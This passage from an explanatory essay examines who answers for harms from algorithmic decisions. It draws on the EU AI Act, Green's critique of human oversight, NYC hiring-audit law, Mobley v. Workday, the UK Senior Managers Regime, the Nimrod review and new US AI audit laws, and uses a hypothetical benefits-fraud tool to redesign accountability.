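- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, although a wrong match may do more harm in their work than almost anywhere else.

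The provider's only duty on automation bias is to help overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias as asymmetric. Awareness is also a modest aim, since doctors trained in AI still did worse when a language model gave them flawed recommendations.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the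 system and inform the provider and the authorities.

The benefits agency would have broken at least one of these rules. The caseworker had the authority to refuse a suspension, but nobody had told him what kinds of mistakes the tool made, and he had little support, with only ten minutes for each file. The analyst knew that three in ten flagged claims in the trial were honest, which was arguably reason enough to stop using the tool until someone had investigated.

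Neither article places a duty on the caseworker. Other laws or his employment contract may do so, but under the AI Act his lack of time and training is the agency's failure. The director therefore could not satisfy Article 26 by pointing out that a member of staff signs every suspension. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act says they commonly believe such duties are the vendor's job.

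These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

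The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they now have to take measures to help staff learn about AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

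### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such policies fail in two ways.

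The first failure is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a human signature, though the SCHUFA ruling has since made this harder in the EU. Discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which policymakers hope will make oversight meaningful, led people in several experiments to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

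Green traces much of this to agencies buying algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff do, and then asking the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

The second failure is that the promise of oversight makes a doubtful tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to show a judge a score that must never change a sentence. If the score may change one, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply, and a judge's discretion is poor protection against them.

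Oversight can also move blame to the overseer. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said on television that the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief's department had chosen to use a system it knew was unreliable in a city with a large Black population. The officers served as a moral crumple zone even if they were careless.

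Green thinks the second problem would remain even if overseers were excellent. If a city uses facial recognition to monitor peaceful protesters, an officer who catches every wrong match would prevent some wrongful arrests. But the city should still not be monitoring them, and the officer's checks would make the programme harder to oppose.

### Making the agency prove that oversight works

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool in two stages before using it in any high-stakes decision. He does not want algorithms to run without a human.

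In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It must show that the use should not be banned outright, and then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. If people will work with the tool, the agency must test how they perform with it, first using members of the public and then staff like its own.

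In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the tool without approval. Green's model for cities is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

A small test could have shown the director of the benefits agency, before anyone lost money, that a caseworker's signature is nearly useless without payslips. Suppose she gives caseworkers 100 flagged claims whose true answers she already knows, and 30 of them are honest. If caseworkers without payslips reject one flag in five more or less at random, they will clear six honest claims and 14 fraudulent ones. That leaves 24 wrongful suspensions and 14 missed frauds, or 38 mistakes, compared with 30 if nobody had reviewed the flags. If caseworkers who can see payslips clear 27 honest claims and only three fraudulent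 ones, they will make six mistakes.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before first using it. The body must describe the specific risks, its arrangements for oversight and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator of the results. It does not have to show by experiment that the oversight works, and the article does not require it to get anyone's approval before using the system.

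One reply to Green is that his evidence mostly concerns oversight as organisations usually arrange it, which is often badly. He cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Green accepts that better design would help but doubts it would solve the problem. This reply doesn't count against his proposal, because an agency with a well-designed process should be able to pass the test.

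Another reply is that an overseer does more than catch errors. As with the bail judges, we may want a person who can explain and reconsider a decision, even if the tool alone would be slightly more accurate. This seems right, but the caseworker with ten minutes for each file can do little explaining or reconsidering, so the argument supports giving overseers more time as much as it supports having them.

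The proposal also has practical drawbacks. A small town may be unable to run experiments, and staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are in their normal work. Green recognises that people's responses to algorithms depend on local details and change over time, and he asks agencies to keep monitoring after adoption.

His remedy could also shift blame. A director who has the council's approval can cite it when the tool fails, much as the police chief cited the officers. But the councillors would have read the evidence and had the power to refuse, and voters can remove them. Responsibility would at least move towards people with real control.

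### Employers who judge whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers tools whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

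The city interpreted these words narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If a company ranks candidates by giving 40 per cent of the marks for the score, 30 per cent for an interview and 30 per cent for references, the law applies because the score has the greatest weight. If the company then raises the interview to 40 per cent and cuts references to 20 per cent, it still uses the same software with the same weight, but the score no longer outweighs the interview. The law then no longer applies, unless the company also uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

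Neither candidates nor researchers can see these weights. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched their assigned employers' websites for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each site. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

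These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, have decided that its tool is outside the definition, have sent notices by email, or be ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty, because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample was also limited to employers that had hired students from Cornell University or offered many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

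The published audits looked suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

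The law gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them. It does not forbid the use of a biased tool, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise such an employer to risk the fine.

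For the first two years, the risk of enforcement was small. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, which is when a candidate most needs somebody to check. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help, but inspectors would still have to argue with employers about how much weight they gave a score.

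The AI Act contains a similar exception. A system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision, and meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. As in New York, the company judges for itself whether the exception applies, but the Act requires the provider to write down its reasons, register the system, and give its assessment to the authorities if they ask. A regulator in the EU can therefore test a written claim, whereas an employer in New York can decide that it is not covered without telling anyone. The exception does not apply to any listed system that profiles people, as the benefits agency's fraud tool appears to do.

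### Whether a vendor is the employer's agent

Local Law 144 binds employers but not the companies that train and sell most of the tools, partly because a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether federal discrimination law applies to those companies.

Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California.

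American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and also to their agents. Mobley's argument runs as follows:

1. Screening out applicants is a traditional part of an employer's job.
2. An employer that hands this task to another company makes that company its agent.
3. Workday's software does not merely pass applications on, but recommends some applicants and rejects others.
4. So Workday is an agent, and the law against discrimination binds it directly.

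In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on this theory. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet seller, which takes over no part of the hiring even if an employer uses its product to sort applicants. She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, leaving mainly the claim that the software had a discriminatory effect.

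Workday denies that it discriminates and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions. SCHUFA made the same defence about the banks, and its strength here depends on how employers set up and used the software. If an employer set the software to reject everyone without a nursing licence, the employer made that choice. If the software ranked applicants by patterns it had learned from earlier hiring, and nobody at the employer read the bottom half of the list, Workday arguably did the screening.

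In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, goes too far in describing the case as having extended liability to vendors. In 2024 the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true in order to decide whether he could sue, and in 2025 it decided that the other applicants' situations were similar enough for them to be invited to join. The court did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated. The certification is the latest step that *Pramana* reports, and the court can reverse it after seeing more evidence.

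*Pramana* similarly credits an earlier case, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, with establishing that existing discrimination law applies to AI hiring tools. But the company settled with the federal employment commission in 2023, and a settlement does not bind other courts. Its software had also rejected all applicants above a certain age, which is much easier to recognise as discrimination than a pattern in thousands of scores.

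If Mobley's theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could sue both the employer and its agent, because the agent's liability does not cancel the employer's. Being able to sue the agent would matter most for applicants like Mobley, who suspects one program but would otherwise have to bring more than 100 separate cases, each against an employer that knows little about how the program works.

### Contracts that return the loss to the user

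Even when a court holds a supplier liable, who pays in the end may depend on the supplier's contract with its customer. Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for how customers use their products and limit how much a customer can recover from them. Some also require the customer to indemnify them, which means covering their losses if someone sues over the customer's use of the product.

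Suppose the benefits agency pays its supplier €200,000 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. Claimants win €2 million from the agency because of errors in the score. The agency can recover at most €200,000 from the supplier and must pay the other €1.8 million itself. If the claimants sue the supplier instead and win, an indemnity clause might allow the supplier to recover the money from the agency.

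Some of this is reasonable, because the supplier can't control whether the agency suspends payments first or asks for payslips, and a small company could not insure itself against every customer's mistakes. But a supplier that risks only €200,000 has less reason to correct a known problem with irregular earnings, though only the supplier can retrain the tool. Courts can also refuse to enforce such clauses, for example when the supplier acted dishonestly. An American court might well hesitate to let a vendor pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

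A contract binds only the parties that signed it. The home-care worker didn't agree to the clause between the agency and the supplier, so it can't take away a claim she has against either of them. It can only change which of them bears the cost, and perhaps which is more careful in future.

The AI Act also leaves some of these matters to contracts. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. In the first case, the parties can agree to divide the duties differently. The original provider must normally help the new one, including by disclosing the system's known limitations and how it fails, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier of general office software could put such a statement in its terms of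 sale, and an agency that used the software to score claimants anyway would have to test it without the supplier's help.

### Liability for defective software

European product liability law lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless, but she must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. It was long uncertain whether software counted as a product. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems. EU countries must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

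The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows. It can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

These rules could help a patient whose cancer grew because diagnostic software missed it, but they would do little for the home-care worker. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. It does not cover purely financial losses such as rent arrears. Discrimination alone does not count as damage either, so a European applicant in Mobley's position could not use the directive against the maker of a hiring tool.

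The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The home-care worker would therefore depend mostly on data protection law and her own country's rules about negligence and public authorities. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show who had been careless.

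## Naming a person who answers for the risk

From outside the agency, the home-care worker could take years to find out who had been careless. An organisation can spare people much of this work by deciding in advance who answers for a risk. Managers call this person a risk owner, someone who has the authority to accept, reduce or refuse a risk and must answer for the choice.

Putting a name on a form is easy, and it does harm if the name belongs to somebody like the caseworker. For the accountability to be real, several conditions have to hold:

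1. One identifiable person holds the responsibility at any given time.
2. That person can refuse the risk, or stop something that has already started.
3. He or she has good enough information to judge the risk.
4. He or she has the time, staff and money to act on that judgement.
5. Someone records the reasons for the decision when it happens.
6. A forum can question the person and impose consequences.

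The caseworker and the director both met the first two conditions. The caseworker met none of the others, while the director could have met the third by asking for the trial result. But nobody recorded why the director thought the tool's errors were acceptable, and no forum asked her. Her case shows that the third condition has to include a duty to seek information, or a risk owner could escape responsibility by not reading reports.

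### Senior managers in British finance

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had dodged accountability for the failures that led to the financial crisis, by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime was meant to stop this. It has covered some firms since 2016 and others since 2019, according to *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

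Goodwin Procter's *FCA revisions to the SMCR regime* explains that the regime applies to people, such as directors and partners, who perform certain senior functions. Each has a statement of responsibilities, a short document listing what they answer for. Banks and the largest other firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that an inspector can look for tasks nobody is responsible for.

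When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that

- the firm broke the rule,
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity concerned, and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

Parliament first passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began. The reasonableness requirement resembles the test for telling a moral crumple zone from negligence, since both depend on what a competent person would have done in the same position.

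The case most like the benefits agency's is that of TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which a company in the same corporate group had built and was to run. The platform failed immediately, many people could not use their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier. It criticised him partly for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Under similar rules, the director of the benefits agency could not defend herself by saying that the supplier had told her the tool worked.

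Fines like this are rare. The first under the regime was £642,430 in 2018, imposed on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower, which was unrelated to supervising other people's work. Fines may be rare because managers now behave better, or because regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. In a 2020 PRA survey, about 95 per cent of firms reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator, so this is fairly weak evidence.

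HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and that the FCA expects to consult on more. The first changes include new rules on statements of responsibilities and on the maps, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). Many of the savings concern criminal record checks, references and directories, which have little to do with who answers for a decision. The statements and maps matter much more, because they are useful only if they are accurate when something goes wrong.

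The regime works well for naming who is responsible, keeping records and imposing consequences. It can't guarantee that a manager has enough staff or money, although a manager who asked for them in writing and was refused would have good evidence that he took reasonable steps.

### Three signatures on the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked and ignited on a hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the accident and published his report in October 2009.

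BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

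BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts. One of these was the risk of fire at the hot duct. At meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off, which both did. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read BAE Systems' reports, and that the project team had left the task to a fairly junior official without proper supervision. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats his complaint that neither asked intelligent questions.

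Each party had someone else to rely on. BAE Systems could expect its customer and an independent adviser to examine the reports. The project team had the manufacturer's expertise and the adviser's endorsement, and QinetiQ could assume that the manufacturer knew its own aircraft. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch nine serious errors in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss about one error in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third sign only because the first has signed, all three will miss one in ten, but the document will still carry three signatures, and readers will probably trust it more than a document with one.

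Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, unlike the commission on the September 2001 attacks. He also attacked "paper safety", the habit of producing long documents that few people read. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles for a good safety case, including that it should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown". An outside contractor can supply an analysis, but the people who operate the aircraft need to understand the argument well enough to notice when it stops being true.

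### Duty holders

The government accepted 80 of the Nimrod Review's 84 recommendations. In a statement on that response, *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority and "an entirely new Duty Holder structure". Ministers rejected the other four recommendations, including a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

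A duty holder is a named officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under his or her command. At the lowest of three levels, a station commander typically holds the duty for daily flying. A more senior officer holds it for a whole type of operation, and the head of the service holds it at the top level. Engineers and manufacturers advise duty holders but cannot accept the risk for them. A duty holder must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and must stop the flying if the remaining risk is not tolerable.

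A single named owner may lack the means to reduce the risk he answers for, so he needs a way to pass it up. Suppose a station commander learns that a duct on his aircraft is unsafe and that replacing it would cost more than his whole budget. He can stop the flights that depend on it, but he can't fix it. He reports the risk to the officer above him, who must find the money, restrict the flying further, or pass the risk up again. This continues until the risk reaches someone who can pay for the repair or defend the decision to fly without it. An officer who can't reduce the risk therefore doesn't have to keep it, and his superiors can't claim they weren't told.

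Of the arrangements considered here, this one comes closest to meeting all six conditions, at least on paper. It is hard to say how many lives it has saved. The new authority opened in 2010, but fatal military accidents are too rare, and the flying too varied, for a simple comparison of the years before and after. The arrangement suits an organisation with a strict chain of command better than one that buys its decisions from several companies.

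### Assessors with limited powers

A risk owner needs honest assessors, and those assessors need some power, because otherwise the owner can ignore them without anyone else knowing. A full veto would make them decision-makers, as the argument about outside evaluators at AI companies showed, but they can have smaller powers.

An assessor can have the right to take a dispute past the executive to the board, which helps when the executive is the problem. Annette Musolino's legal question about Robodebt would have been harder to drop if she had had the right to put it to someone above the official who ran the scheme, and that person had had a duty to answer.

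A right to stop work goes further, but only for a short time. The assessor halts the activity, and the risk owner must then decide whether to restart it and sign the decision. A stop does much less harm than a permanent refusal, so it should need less evidence. Under the rule for choosing between two mistakes, if carrying on with a serious fault is 50 times as bad as a needless two-day pause, the assessor should stop work whenever the probability of a serious fault is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Most of her stops will turn out to be needless, and the organisation has to treat that as normal. If it criticises her for every false alarm, she will soon stop work only when she is nearly certain.

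The third power is a rule that the decision-maker must follow the advice or publish reasons for departing from it. Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers take advice from an independent committee on how much the country may emit over each five-year period. They can choose a different limit but must then publish their reasons. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply to each recommendation from the NTSB, which investigated the Uber death, and must explain any refusal. The NTSB can't make the department act, but Congress and the families of later victims can read the department's written reasons for refusing.

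A rule that requires reasons only for departing from advice favours following it. Kentucky's bail law favoured release in the same way. If the advice is sometimes poor, the rule rewards people for following it without thinking. For high-stakes decisions, it would be better to ask for a sentence or two of reasons whether or not people follow the advice. Somebody must also be able to reject inadequate reasons, such as the "flight risk" that satisfied the Kentucky law.

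### The three lines model

Many companies arrange these roles using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised in 2020. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and own its risks. The second is specialists, such as compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines.

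Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He proposed that the first line be the researchers and product developers who build AI models. The second would be teams for risk management, legal compliance or similar work, and the third would be an internal audit team. He expected this to help companies find risks that nobody was covering and manage risk more effectively. It should also help the board, since directors would no longer rely solely on executives to learn what the executives were doing.

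The research team at an AI company may believe that the safety team is responsible for any dangerous ability in a new model, while the safety team believes it only runs tests. Under the three lines model, the head of research owns the risk. The safety team answers for the quality of its tests and for whether it objected strongly enough, and internal audit answers for noticing if the two teams stopped communicating.

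Schuett's argument rests mainly on reasoning and on practice in other industries, not on trials in AI companies. Banks used the model before the 2008 crisis, and it did not protect them. One reason is that extra lines create the same temptation as the Nimrod's three signatures. The first line can take more risk because others will check its work, and the others may assume that the experts in the first line know what they are doing. The model also depends on expertise, and in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Schuett expects few companies to be able to create an AI risk management system internally. A company that buys one from consultants may find that nobody on its own staff can question it.

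The model meets the first condition only if the company names one executive in the first line as the owner, because "the research department" can't explain itself to a board. The model meets the last condition only if the board is willing to remove that executive or refuse a release.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In 2026 American states began to regulate outside audits of AI companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California and New York have similar safety laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires the largest developers to have an independent audit.

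The duty applies from 1 January 2028 to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every year such a company must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act's main requirements, including that it follow its own published safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, though the company may require her to read it on its premises and take no notes away. She signs the report, and within 30 days the company must publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and send a redacted copy to the state.

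The Act also makes it harder for officers and directors to claim they didn't know about a danger. Employees can report dangers anonymously inside the company, and the company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

But the auditor measures the company mostly against rules the company wrote. If a framework sets a lenient limit and the company respects it, the audit will be clean. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

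The Act requires the company to give the state the names of three contacts, who receive inquiries but may have no authority over any model. The Act comes closer to naming a risk owner where it requires the auditor to assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the law's requirements. But the executive who ensures that the company follows its framework may not be the one who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

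California has regulated the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies there need not have audits, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that they must. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would be expected to affect their objectivity. The other law lets the state approve "independent verification organisations", which companies can hire if they wish. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

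These independence rules would have barred a firm from designing the fraud tool's controls and then auditing them. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

In California, an audit can also help a company reduce its legal liability for harm. This gives companies a reason to pay for audits, but it also lets them use audits to avoid blame. A company that expected a lawsuit over its hiring tool might ask for an audit of its data security, then present itself as having a good audit. A court should therefore ask whether the auditor examined what caused the harm before giving the company any credit.

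### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the six companies that signed agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

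At a December meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines do not make the accord binding, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as nonbinding.

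Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it leaves open who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so it could benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. But her point is easy to check against the accord, and it seems right.

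### Acting on a bad audit

| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company need an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | No | It has promised to hire an auditor |
| Who may do it? | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | A registered auditor who meets the state's rules on independence | An "independent" auditor or evaluator |
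| What follows a bad result? | The company publishes it, and the Attorney General can sue over some violations | The report has to include remedies | A board committee should make sure that the company fixes the problem |

Suppose an auditor in Illinois finds that a company released a model without running the tests in its own framework, and recommends that the company withdraw the model until it has run them. The Act does not require anyone to follow the recommendation. The Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and for the biggest it is far less. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

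Publication may matter more than the fine. Customers and insurers can read the report, and after the next accident a lawyer can ask the directors what they did when they received it. But publication only helps if readers can still understand the report after redaction.

On this question the voluntary accord is better than the Illinois law because it gives the board committee the job of seeing that problems are fixed, but nobody outside the company can enforce that. Illinois could combine the two by adding a follow-or-explain rule. For each serious finding, the company would have to name the executive who owns the risk. Within 30 days, that executive would have to either accept the recommendation, with a date for carrying it out, or sign a published refusal. A refusal would sometimes be right, since auditors make mistakes. The next year, the auditor would report whether the company had kept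 its dates.

### Redesigning the benefits agency

With these tools, the director of the benefits agency could arrange things differently.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person can do | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | The director | Choose between thresholds with known error rates, or use none | The agency's board, which can withdraw the tool, and a parliamentary committee |
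| Whether to pause the tool | The analyst | Stop new suspensions for up to ten working days | The director, who must restart or withdraw the tool in writing |
| Whether to suspend one claim | The caseworker | Refuse, or wait for payslips | An appeals officer, before the money stops |
| Whether to report or correct a fault | A named manager at the supplier | Warn the agency, retrain the tool | The director, under the contract |

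The director now sets the threshold instead of the analyst, who prepares several options with the number of honest people each would flag. The director then picks one and writes down why. If the director allows suspensions only above a 0.9 probability of fraud, no more than about one in ten suspensions should turn out to be wrong, a figure everyone can check.

Each month an investigator reopens 50 suspensions chosen at random. The analyst pauses the tool if nine or more of the claimants were honest. If one in ten of all suspended claimants is honest, chance will lead to a pause in about 6 per cent of months. If three in ten are honest, as in the original trial, there will be a pause in about 98 per cent of months. The analyst needs no one's permission, so a director who is worried about her savings target can't delay the pause. But she can end it by signing a statement that the board will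 read.

The caseworker asks for payslips before he suspends anyone, which costs money. If the agency flags 12,000 claims a year and each check takes 20 minutes, the checks add 4,000 hours of work, enough for two to three extra staff. The director has to find the money for them. If the board refuses it, she can flag fewer claims or switch the tool off, just as a duty holder can ground an aircraft. She shouldn't keep the rule and let caseworkers skip the check.

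For each flagged claim, the software logs the score, the version of the tool, the threshold in force, and who approved it. It also logs which documents the caseworker opened, what he decided, and why. A separate file holds the manual's warnings, the trial results, the monthly samples, and the date the director received each. An ombudsman could then quickly find out whether the director knew about the errors or whether the analyst never told her. The agency should keep the log for longer than an appeal can take, and the supplier should not be able to edit it.

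An outside auditor reviews the whole arrangement once a year, and the director replies to each finding under the follow-or-explain rule. The letter to a claimant states that the director answers for the use of the tool, and it gives the telephone number of an officer who can restore the claimant's payments that day.

The home-care worker would still have scored 83. But the caseworker would have asked for her payslips, which matched her reported earnings, and her payments would not have stopped. If the agency had made a mistake with her payslips, she could have appealed before she fell behind on her rent.

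### Scapegoats and defensive decisions

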